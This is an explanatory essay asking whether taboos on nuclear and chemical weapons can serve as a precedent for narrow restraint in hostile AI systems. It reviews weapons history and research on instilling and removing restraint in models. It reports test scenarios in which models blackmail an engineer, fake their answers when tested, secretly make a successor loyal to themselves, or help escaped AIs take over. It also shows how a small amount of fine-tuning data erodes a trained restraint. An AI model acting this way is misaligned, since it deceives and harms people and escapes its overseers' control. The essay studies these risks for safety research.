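# State weapons taboos and restraint in hostile AI systems: where the comparison fails

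## What weapons taboos are and why they are compared with restraint in AI

A weapons taboo is a shared belief that using a certain weapon is illegitimate whatever its military value. Nuclear weapons and poison gas are the standard examples. States have fought many wars since 1945, some very brutal, but have mostly avoided using either weapon. This record raises the hope that an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose aims oppose those of humans might still keep a few narrow restraints, such as not making threats. Whether the record supports that hope depends on what caused the restraint among states and whether the same causes can operate in a machine.

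### Taboo, habit, law and deterrence

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as "a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons". The taboo is the belief that such use is wrong, not non-use itself. It is stronger than an ordinary norm partly because it draws what Tannenwald calls a "bright line". Any use crosses that line, even of a small warhead on a battlefield, and people expect terrible consequences if it is crossed. Unusually for a taboo, it doesn't stop nuclear states from owning the weapons and openly preparing to use them.

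A habit is only a pattern of behaviour, so people can break it without outraging anyone. A taboo also involves a belief that breaking the pattern would be wrong, and this belief can form before the pattern does. Tannenwald notes that political and military leaders spoke of a nuclear taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use. Habit can also help create a taboo, because years of non-use for any reason, even a shortage of bombs, can become a convention that people eventually feel obliged to follow.

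A taboo is also distinct from a law. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty explicitly banned the use of nuclear weapons. The World Court had found in 1996 that their use was "generally" unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. A ban treaty has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. By contrast, a widely ratified convention forbids states to make, hold or use chemical weapons. Both the taboo and the law rule them out, so the two are hard to tell apart.

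Deterrence is restraint caused by fear of retaliation. It explains little where the other side could not retaliate in kind, and *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) lists several such cases. The United States used no nuclear weapons for about ten years after 1945, when it had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage. It later dropped conventional explosives equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs on Vietnam, but no nuclear weapons. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, even though it was losing there. Tannenwald treats the taboo as a necessary but partial explanation, and other scholars give more weight to prudence.

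No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. States have used chemical weapons repeatedly, but other governments still treat their use as a breach. Armies used gas heavily in the First World War and mostly avoided it in the Second, though Japan used it in China. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and Bashar al-Assad's government used it in the Syrian civil war. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, did not restore Syria's vote until July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In September, Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) reported new accusations. In November, Sudan was missing from Africa's line-up for the OPCW's Executive Council, a setback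 that Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, describes as adding to the pressure on the country. That same month, 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop using tear gas in Ukraine, as Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports.

### How an AI model gets its behaviour

A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, the numbers inside that function, determine how it behaves, and they are set by training rather than written by hand. In training, a program feeds the model passages from a huge body of mostly human writing, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers then fine-tune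 the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. They may show it examples of good answers, or reward answers that people rate highly.

A copy is one running instance of a model. A company can run thousands of copies at once, all with the same weights and therefore the same tendencies. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them to produce a model with rather different tendencies.

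This process gives developers only indirect control over a model's goals. The philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AIs learn their goals through an opaque procedure instead of being given them directly. The reward may not match what the developers wanted, or a model may learn a goal that fits their wishes in training but not in new situations.

A hostile AI is an AI system whose aims oppose those of humans or of another AI it deals with. Even a system with mundane goals and no hatred could have reason to take what people hold, because power and resources help with almost any aim. Goldstein limits the discussion to systems that can also reason strategically and that have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. Yet something like a taboo would be most valuable in those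 much stronger systems, because a restraint inside the agent could still hold after the other side lost the ability to retaliate and deterrence stopped working.

### The hope, and Finnveden's backup plans

States have refrained from using chemical and nuclear weapons in war without being decent in general. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people, many of them with poison gas, yet it never fired its stocks of nerve agent at Allied armies, even as it lost the war. The Soviet Union fought a savage war in Afghanistan and left without using a nuclear weapon. If regimes that broke almost every other rule kept this one, then restraint about one kind of act can exist without good aims, and an agent with bad aims will not necessarily do every bad thing that would serve them. This gives AI developers a much smaller target. If they fail to give a system good aims, they might still leave it with a narrow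 disposition, meaning one limited tendency that survives even though its other aims are bad.

A taboo is a useful model for restraint in AI because it rules out an act without requiring agreement about which outcomes are best. Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that the most important motives for safety are those that lead an AI to reject options for rogue behaviour, and that these leave more room for error than trying to make an AI care about the same long-term outcomes as people do. Carlsmith is discussing AIs that follow instructions safely, so applying his point to a hostile AI is an inference. One also cannot assume that models absorb the nuclear taboo from human writing, since 95% of the games between models in the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) involved tactical nuclear use.

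In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden makes the case for aiming at narrow dispositions. He considers what would happen if developers could not align powerful AI systems, or make them act as people intend, and no agreement stopped anyone from building them. Some of the resulting systems would still be worse to share a world with than others, and Finnveden's "backup plans" are attempts to get the less bad ones. These plans could matter, for instance, if AIs had escaped human control and had a real chance of taking over, but humanity could still fight back. Both sides might then do better from a deal than from a conflict, if the AIs were disposed to make one. Finnveden's list of useful traits includes a lack of spite and some concern that humans get what they themselves want.

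Such traits should be easier to influence than alignment as a whole, partly because the obstacles differ. Corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, may be an unnatural property for a system with goals, because an AI that people have switched off cannot pursue them. This difficulty does not apply to spite, since a system could strongly resist correction and still place no value on hurting anyone. Human values as a whole are hard to instil because they are so complex that no ordinary training run would produce them by chance. A lack of spite is simple enough that some ways of training might produce it fairly often, and researchers could look for those ways.

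Fine-tuning is the obvious way to instil the trait, but Finnveden doubts that it is enough. The trait would have to hold in strange future situations in which humans have lost control. Developers cannot stage those situations in advance, so fine-tuning may fix only the cases they can test. Backup plans also matter only if alignment has failed, in which case simple remedies such as fine-tuning for good behaviour have presumably failed too. Finnveden therefore wants researchers to vary the training data and methods more broadly to learn which conditions tend to produce which traits. As a last resort, developers could train several models, test them all and deploy the best. Finnveden calls this a "hail-mary" because a model might recognise the test and fake its answers, and rates all such schemes well below successful alignment.

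People may be able to shape a hostile AI's dispositions even if they can't align it. Julian Stastny's talk *Plan B* (2025), on research that follows up Finnveden's proposal, offers some reasons. A model might behave well in training only so that it can pursue a hidden aim later. Almost any hidden aim would lead to the same good behaviour, so training doesn't determine which one the model has, and a modest influence might make the difference between a harmless aim and a vicious one. The model probably also uses some of the same internal machinery for its hidden aim and its outward conduct, in which case training on the conduct also affects part of the aim. And since concealment takes effort, a model might conceal only some of its aims and leave the rest open to change.

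Stastny calls these considerations "super theoretical". The reply about hidden aims is also awkward, because if training does not determine which hidden aim a model has, it does not keep a benign one in place either.

### When a precedent carries over

Finnveden reasons from how training works and does not use weapons taboos. No published work appears to go through the sources of restraint among states one by one and ask whether a hostile AI has them. Goldstein comes closest, arguing that each side in a war keeps to limits on nuclear weapons and gas because it expects the other side to do so. Such limits usually require the two sides to be similar enough that a breach by one has an equivalent for the other. A war between humans and AI might lack that similarity, since an AI has no body for a germ to infect and perhaps no cities. Goldstein's argument concerns how two sides coordinate, and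 it does not settle whether either has an inner aversion to the weapon.

Other works draw related comparisons. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) cites Tannenwald's taboo while discussing norms for the people who use AI, not restraint in the AI itself. *Lessons from the Cold War* likens humanity and advanced AI to two nuclear powers that fear each other's retaliation, which is deterrence rather than a taboo. Most steps from weapons taboos to hostile AI are therefore inferences across two separate literatures, and they need to be tested.

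Counting resemblances between two cases is not enough to justify an analogy, because a resemblance can be real but irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same formal rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. The philosopher Mary Hesse accepted an analogy only if causes connect the features of the known case and nobody has shown that the new case lacks an essential part of that causal connection. Paul Bartha's later version requires a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the inferred feature, and no critical difference that would break the connection in the new case.

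Biologists face this problem whenever they reason from animals to people. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the philosopher Daniel Steel's account of how they handle it, with aflatoxins, a family of mould poisons, as the main example. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. Humans resemble both animals in many ways, so researchers compared how each species metabolises the poison, stage by stage. The first stage is similar in all three. At the next stage, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, but rats and humans do not. Rats were the better guide because they share with humans the step on which the cancer depends. Steel's method also suits cases where nobody can study the target directly, such as a powerful hostile AI. Researchers can compare the stages they can observe, such as how training instils a disposition in present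 models.

The same rule applies to weapons taboos, which are a precedent for hostile AI only if the mechanism that produced them is present there too. If it is absent, a hostile AI might still show restraint for some other reason, but the conduct of states is no evidence that it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes an idea that deserves investigation from one that is probably true, and an analogy can establish that an idea deserves investigation without making it probable. The weapons record is enough to make restraint in hostile AI worth investigating, because it shows that at least one kind of agent can have bad aims and still observe a narrow restraint.

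The restraint of states has four likely supports, and an AI might have each of them, lack it or be able to acquire it:

- Learned aversion: people grow up in societies that teach horror of these weapons, until leaders hardly consider using them. A model learns from the writing of those same societies, by a very different process.
- Many people who can refuse, since an order to use the weapon has to pass through advisers, officers and crews. A thousand copies of one model share a single set of weights.
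- Retaliation and repeated dealings. A state that uses gas today has to live with its enemies and its neighbours afterwards, which may not be true of an AI that could win outright in one stroke.
- Reputation, which a state carries for decades under the same name. Developers can copy, alter or replace a model in an afternoon.

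## Why states have held back from nuclear and chemical weapons

Scholars disagree about why states have not used nuclear and chemical weapons in wars where the weapons would have helped. Some point to moral aversion, others to fear of retaliation, concern for reputation, the convenience of a simple rule or the habits of armed forces. Most accept a mixture of these causes. The relative weight of each cause matters for the comparison with AI because the causes stop working under different conditions, and perhaps only some of those conditions would apply to a hostile AI.

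### The nuclear taboo in American decisions

The best evidence for a moral taboo comes from records of private meetings, where leaders had no public to impress. Tannenwald studied archives, memoirs and interviews on four American wars against enemies who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. If only material considerations mattered, officials should have talked about targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. A taboo should have led them to mention a prohibition too, either as something others would punish them for breaking or as a reason in itself not to use the weapons.

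In 1945 hardly anyone regarded nuclear weapons as taboo. Leaders were already used to burning cities, and the firestorms in Tokyo had caused more destruction than the atomic bombs. Of Americans surveyed afterwards, 80% approved of the atomic attacks.

By the Korean War, American officials were talking about atomic weapons differently. Late in 1950 Chinese troops entered the war and threatened the American-led forces with disaster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, gave military reasons against using atomic bombs. They argued that the country needed nearly all its bombs to defend Europe, that Korea offered few good targets, and that other enemies would fear the bomb less if it was used and failed to decide the battle. A State Department official also warned that the world would react far more strongly to an atomic attack than to a conventional one with the same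 results, because people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When President Harry Truman seemed to tell reporters that atomic weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister rushed to Washington. Some generals pressed for atomic attacks on Chinese cities, but Truman later recalled that he could not give an order that would kill 25 million people.

Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, is a better test because he did not share this aversion. Other people's aversion still restrained him. He thought atomic weapons were more cost-effective than conventional ones, and the National Security Council discussed using them seven times in the spring of 1953. In these meetings, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "tabu" that the government would have to destroy, and Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out the bomb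 for the time being. Public opinion seems to have worried them more than Soviet retaliation did.

The taboo did not restrain the Eisenhower administration much in Korea. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China if the peace talks collapsed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them with atomic weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody found out whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald concludes that the United States avoided using nuclear weapons in Korea partly through luck. The taboo kept it from resorting to the bomb casually, which left time for the war to end in another way.

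American officials gave little serious thought to using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, said later that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war the United States actually fought. He recalled very little fear that the Soviet Union or China would retaliate with their own. Officials did fear a wider war with China, though the generals rated that risk lower than the politicians did. By 1991 a senior official could reportedly dismiss the nuclear option against Iraq with the words "We just don't do things like that". In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald take the remark as a sign that the taboo had become part of how American leaders saw their country.

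A sceptic can argue that the United States gave up little by abstaining in 1991, because it had other means. Price and Tannenwald reply that the taboo is one reason why it had them. In the 1950s American governments bought nuclear weapons to save money on conventional forces, but later governments spent heavily on advanced conventional weapons that they would feel able to use. Even the military objections in Korea may have had moral roots. Officers tended to find plenty of targets if they favoured the bomb and none if they opposed it. American troops also lacked training for nuclear combat, partly because Truman had been reluctant to plan for it. This reply is plausible, but it makes the taboo's influence hard to disprove, since almost any practical obstacle can count as one of its effects.

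### How gas became a separate kind of weapon

Price and Tannenwald trace the special status of gas to a series of accidents. Horror alone does not explain it, since shrapnel and firebombs are horrible too. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shell existed yet, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany began lethal gas warfare in the First World War with chlorine, and defended it as no crueller than blowing soldiers to bits. After the war, the chemical industry and the gas-warfare lobby in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks to win tariffs and preserve their departments. The campaign backfired, because the fear it spread led to new efforts to ban gas.

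At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised governments to treat gas like high explosive and forbid it only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through a ban on any first use. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the main ban on chemical warfare for most of the century.

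The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a total ban like Hughes's is easier to keep than the partial one that the experts wanted. Enemies who cannot negotiate can still observe a limit if it is so obvious that each expects the other to recognise it. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling compares "no gas" with "some gas". If a rule allowed gas only against soldiers, or only for the defending side, the two sides would have to settle how much was permissible, where and in what circumstances, and "no gas" avoids those questions. On this view, which does not depend on moral feeling, restraint in the Second World War was voluntary and reciprocal, and the Geneva Protocol only provided a line that both sides could keep under threat of retaliation in kind.

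Tannenwald objects that such lines are not natural and people have to draw them. The smallest nuclear weapons do less damage than a large conventional raid, so destructive power alone does not explain why they are classed with the hydrogen bomb. A worldwide protest movement, governments without nuclear weapons and the United Nations did much to create that class, and the United States resisted their efforts for years. Schelling's argument is therefore better at explaining why a clear line lasts than why it was drawn where it was.

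### Fear of retaliation and concern for reputation

Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation for restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union after the late 1950s, when each could devastate the other. It also fits the Second World War in Europe, where both sides had gas and warned each other not to use it. But Price and Tannenwald list several wars in which armies refrained from using gas although nobody could have retaliated with it, including the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. In the Pacific, the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where it would have been extremely effective.

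The list is a little too favourable to the taboo, since American forces used a great deal of tear gas in Vietnam and denied that the ban covered it. Price and Tannenwald's comparison with other weapons is a stronger argument. States in the Second World War had good reason to fear firebombing and submarine attacks on merchant ships, but that fear did not stop them from using both against their enemies. Something else must explain why fear of retaliation deterred them from using gas.

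Deterrence can also restrain a state whose victim has no nuclear weapons, because the victim may have an ally that does, and because using the bomb today makes it easier for others to use it later. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, note that scholars call states "self-deterred" when they hold back for fear of setting such a precedent. Tannenwald found little evidence of this worry in the American records of the 1950s. Nuclear arsenals have also failed to deter attacks by states without them. China attacked American troops in Korea, Argentina attacked Britain in the Falklands, and Iraq attacked both Israel and American forces in 1991, when Israel and the United States together had about 20,000 warheads. Tannenwald suggests that such attackers may have relied on the taboo to protect them.

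The political scientist T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, puts more weight on reputation. A government that used nuclear weapons would lose standing with allies, neutral countries and its own citizens, so it may hold back even against an enemy that cannot retaliate. Each such decision strengthens a tradition, a shared expectation that states treat these weapons differently from others. Paul (2010) defended this term against Tannenwald's "taboo". A tradition discourages use without ruling it out as a taboo would, so a desperate government might still use the weapons.

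Korea fits Paul's explanation well. Truman's officials feared that an atomic attack would cost the United States its support in Asia, and diplomats reported accusations that it would use atomic weapons on Asians but not on Europeans. Goddard and Larkin also cite research on Cold War wargames in which the players, drawn from the American elite, worried about looking like warmongers. Concern for reputation can restrain a leader who has no moral aversion to a weapon, but only if other people already object to it morally, because otherwise using it would not damage the government's reputation.

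### Germany's unused nerve agents

Germany never used its main nerve agent, tabun, although its factories made thousands of tonnes of it and the Allies had none. Horror of gas cannot explain this restraint, since the same leaders ran gas chambers. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that the German army and its chemists had no qualms about gas as a weapon. His explanation is mostly practical. When the war began, Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest agents. Early victories with conventional weapons then made gas seem less necessary, and a growing shortage of raw materials lowered its priority further. Fear of Allied retaliation also significantly influenced at least the armed forces.

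The eastern front helps to separate fear of retaliation from another possible cause of restraint. Price and Tannenwald suggest that European states came to see gas as unacceptable in wars among "civilized" nations and less so elsewhere. Nazi leaders recognised no such bond with the Soviet Union, and about three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity. Yet Germany did not use its nerve agents against the Red Army, which had chemical weapons of its own. The people it killed in gas chambers had no means of retaliation. Fear of retaliation fits both facts, but a sense of shared civilisation does not fit Germany's restraint towards the Red Army.

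Legro attributes the poor preparation for gas warfare largely to organisational culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how to fight. A service trains and equips itself for the kind of war it believes in and neglects other kinds, regardless of treaties. The collapse of limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships early in the war supports this explanation. Governments had agreed to those limits too, but the German navy had planned for such attacks, whereas no major service had built its plans around gas.

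Price and Tannenwald answer that legal and moral opposition had helped keep gas from becoming a standard weapon. Both explanations can be true, since earlier opposition may have shaped the armies that went to war in 1939 even if it meant nothing to Hitler in 1944. If so, a regime can inherit a restraint from institutions it did not build, without sharing the beliefs behind it.

### Whom the violators attacked

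In the main violations since the First World War, the victims had little or no ability to retaliate in kind. This was true of the Ethiopians whom Italy gassed in 1935–36, and of the victims of Japan, Iraq and Assad's government. Japan provides the most direct comparison, because it used gas against Chinese forces, who could not retaliate, but not on any scale against the Americans, who had warned that they would.

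This pattern partly supports deterrence as an explanation. But many armies that had gas did not use it, even against opponents who could not retaliate. In the First World War, both sides used gas heavily although both could retaliate. Fear of retaliation seems to explain the violators' choice of enemies better than it explains why there have been so few violators.

The excuses also changed over time. In the 1920s the American senator David Reed could still argue in public that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Italy and Iraq did not use this defence. Italy's government argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to be ranked as a civilised nation. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of its war with Iran, and then endorsed the general ban while asserting a right to defend its territory. Price and Tannenwald see this change as evidence that the taboo had grown stronger. The taboo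 had grown stronger at least as a limit on what governments could say in public, but Iraq kept to that limit while still using gas on people.

### How a norm outlasts a violation

A taboo is a belief about conduct, so a single violation does not destroy it as long as enough others still treat the act as a violation. They can also preserve it, less honourably, by deciding that it did not protect the victims. After Italy used gas in Ethiopia, some observers expected gas to be routine in the next European war. Others regarded colonial wars as a separate matter, which preserved the expectation of restraint within Europe but left Ethiopians and other colonised peoples unprotected.

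Punishment protects more people, but other governments have to be willing to impose it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, but Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's vote, and the suspension outlasted Assad's rule. The penalty came too late for the victims, but it made it harder for other governments to cite Syria as proof that using chemical weapons had become normal.

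The disputes of late 2026 over Sudan and over Russia's use of tear gas in Ukraine are part of the same process. Tear gas is a hard case because police forces use it legally and the convention forbids it only as a method of warfare. If governments tolerate its use on the battlefield, the rule moves from banning all gas towards allowing some.

A victim who punishes an attack with the same weapon may restore fear, but both sides are then treating the weapon as usable. Restraint on bombing cities broke down this way in the Second World War, as each side answered raids with more raids. *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* compares the nuclear norm with the norm against strategic bombing and concludes that the nuclear norm is more fragile than most analysts think.

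Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since the norm against their use formed, so the norm has never been tested by a violation. As Goddard and Larkin note, Vladimir Putin has made nuclear threats since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has not carried them out. Moral aversion, fear of a Western response and concern for Russia's standing with friendly countries could each explain this, so the case is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

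### What the explanations predict

Explanations that fit past restraint equally well can predict different futures. Goddard and Larkin show this by asking how precise, low-yield nuclear weapons would affect restraint. The warhead on the American Minuteman III missile has a yield of 300 kilotons, and about half of these warheads should land within 120 to 200 metres of their target. Crews can set the yield of the newer B61-12 bomb as low as 0.3 kilotons, and its guidance may bring it within five metres of its target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons that explode in the air.

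They divide fear of retaliation into two causes, the damage a war would do and the belief that the enemy would fight it. They separate the taboo on nuclear weapons from the older rule against killing civilians, and add a fifth cause, the continuing argument over which moral rules apply.

| Source of restraint | Why states hold back | Expected effect of precise weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Retaliation would cause unacceptable damage | Smaller expected damage may make use more likely |
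| Credibility | Leaders believe that the enemy would carry out its threats | More believable threats may make use less likely |
| Taboo | Any nuclear use is wrong | No change |
| Protection of civilians | Nuclear weapons kill civilians indiscriminately | Fewer expected civilian deaths may make use more likely |
| Argument between norms | Governments and campaigners dispute which rules apply | Use may become more or less likely, depending on who wins |

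The credibility prediction may not hold if weapons become precise enough to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal. Their owner may then be tempted to strike first, and the enemy may fire early for fear of losing its weapons.

The moral rule against indiscriminate killing has supported nuclear restraint, but people can also use it to defend precise nuclear weapons. When campaigners condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, supporters of precise weapons can reply that a nuclear weapon that spares civilians meets the campaigners' own standard. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this kind of argument in the 1980s, when Catholic bishops attacked deterrence for relying on mass slaughter. If such arguments succeed, governments may come to care more about whether a weapon is precise than whether it is nuclear. These predictions are untested because no state has used a precise nuclear weapon, and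 researchers still dispute what public opinion surveys show about the strength of the nuclear taboo.

### What each explanation would require of an AI

None of these works discusses AI, so applying their explanations to it is an inference. If moral aversion restrained states, a hostile AI would need its own aversion, strong enough to hold even when the forbidden act would let it win. Eisenhower's case suggests that a leader without the aversion can still be restrained by depending on allies and voters who have it. An AI that needed nobody's cooperation would not be restrained in this way.

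Fear of retaliation would restrain an AI only if it valued something that others could still damage after it had acted. Concern for reputation would restrain it only if it expected later dealings with others who remember the act and can tell which system was responsible. A clear line would help only if the AI already had some such motive, because the line shows where to stop but gives no reason to stop. Schelling's argument also affects which restraints are worth aiming for. Gas is fairly easy to recognise, but a threat can shade into a warning or a hard bargain, so a rule against threats may be closer to the ambiguous limit "some gas" than to the clear limit "no gas".

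Legro's explanation depends least on the AI's character. German commanders lacked raw materials and, at first, the means to deliver their newest agents, and they could not have obtained these quickly even if they had changed their minds. People could try to keep a hostile AI similarly unprepared by denying it the tools and access that a forbidden act would require. This would work only while the AI needed a long time to acquire them on its own.

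States that broke the ban on gas mostly used it against victims who could not retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, for example, while Germany did not use it in battle against the Allies, who could have responded with their own. A hostile AI might gain enough power to leave humanity unable to retaliate, and its situation would resemble Italy's more closely as its power grew.

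## Restraint learned in a society and restraint produced by training

An AI strong enough to ignore retaliation would hold back only if it had its own aversion. People acquire an aversion to a weapon from other people over decades, and nobody controls the process. A model would have to acquire one from training, which a single company controls and can finish in months.

### How a taboo enters a state

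Campaigners usually start a weapons taboo. They can't give orders to an army, but they can persuade people to treat one weapon as different from the rest. In February 1918, while both sides were firing gas shells on the Western Front, the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to the warring governments to give up gas. The protest movement of the 1950s campaigned in a similar way against nuclear weapons.

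Law then gives the objection a fixed wording. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had no enforcement mechanism, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. But armies can teach a written rule, and they do instruct their officers in the laws of war, partly because the Geneva Conventions of 1949 require it. An officer who learned early in their career that gas is forbidden, and who has never trained with it, will probably have no plan for using it decades later.

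A taboo can restrain leaders who don't share the feeling behind it, as Eisenhower's case showed, as long as they worry about how others will see them. A leader can also make it harder to change policy later. Franklin Roosevelt declared in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first, and any successor who wanted to use gas first would have had to go back on that statement publicly.

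People who hold the taboo also have to keep reminding one another of it. An adviser who proposes the forbidden weapon learns from colleagues' faces that it was a mistake. If they stopped reacting this way, the treaty would stay in force, but the next adviser would find the proposal easier to make.

### How a rule enters a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from writing that includes the Red Cross appeal against gas, the treaties, and the arguments of officers who wanted to use gas. The training program rewards the model equally for predicting each, so it can then write like someone who abhors the weapon or like someone who recommends it.

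Developers then fine-tune the model towards written rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its model Claude. It has about 20,000 words, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude towards the constitution. Anthropic first trains the model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, all written by other models. It then trains the model on example conversations. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program strengthens whatever produced the well-rated ones.

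The documents a model is trained on early affect what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

Including ethical reasons in training examples also seems to matter. Kutasov and colleagues tested models in invented situations where an unethical act, such as blackmailing an engineer, would serve the model's goal. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which users ask for advice about their own dilemmas worked at least as well with far less text, although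 these conversations were quite unlike the test.

Officers' education has the same mixture of rules, examples and reasons. The daily reminding has no good counterpart in a model. A released model's weights stay fixed until the company trains it again, so a user who is appalled by an answer doesn't change them.

The restraint may also belong more to a character the model plays than to the model as a whole. In one test by Kutasov and colleagues, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The American official who said in 1991 that "we" don't do things like that was also relying on an identity, but changing a name in a document cannot take away an official's national identity.

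### What happens when the text is about AI

Even if human writing about weapons does not give a model a taboo, writing about how AIs behave might. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the third and fourth, the researchers left the text unfiltered and added about 1% of invented documents, such as news reports, papers and stories. These documents showed AIs misbehaving in the third model's data and behaving well in the fourth's.

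The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one, and the bad one would help an AI towards almost any goal. In one question, the AI designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations from 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no document had been written for them.

| What the model read | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, textbook questions |
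|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AIs misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Giving the model good examples therefore worked better than giving it none. The result on the textbook questions matters more because it shows that the model had learned more than the answers to situations it had read about. Some of the difference remained after all four models went through the same fine-tuning. When the instructions also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 34% of the time.

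Unexpectedly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs did better after fine-tuning than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to remove. They also acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting autonomously.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers added 340 million tokens of the documents after pretraining, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. Documents that showed AIs behaving well still helped on the original questions, though less. More realistic tests, including conversations and tasks the model carried out by itself, mostly showed no consistent difference between those documents and ones that showed AIs behaving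 badly. In the conversations, models trained on either kind did as well as or better than a model trained on neither, so the documents may have worked mainly by making the subject of good conduct more prominent.

Training on text about AI shapes a model's disposition, but so far the effect is strongest in situations that resemble those in the text. This is a problem for anyone hoping to instill a taboo in a model this way, since the restraint would matter most in a situation unlike any in the training documents.

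### Who can remove the restraint, and who would notice

Nobody can repeal a taboo. Eisenhower wanted to be rid of the nuclear taboo, but it was still in place when he left office in 1961. A more recent norm can disappear much faster. Britain condemned Germany's release of chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, but was using gas itself by September. In either case, an army that intends to use a forbidden weapon needs new plans, training and supplies, so many people find out, though the public may not. The American plan of 1953 to attack China was secret, but the officials who approved it knew that they were breaking with a rule.

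Anyone who has a model's weights may need only a few training examples to remove a restraint. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. The model read 190 million tokens about a charter of rules that dispatchers ought to follow even when a cheaper crew was available. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew that the charter favoured was also the cheapest. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

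The 2% also changed how the model responded to cost. Before, it kept to the charter at about the same rate however expensive the approved crew became, and in that respect its restraint resembled a taboo. Afterwards, it kept to the charter less often as the price rose, so its restraint was more like a preference that it would give up to save enough money.

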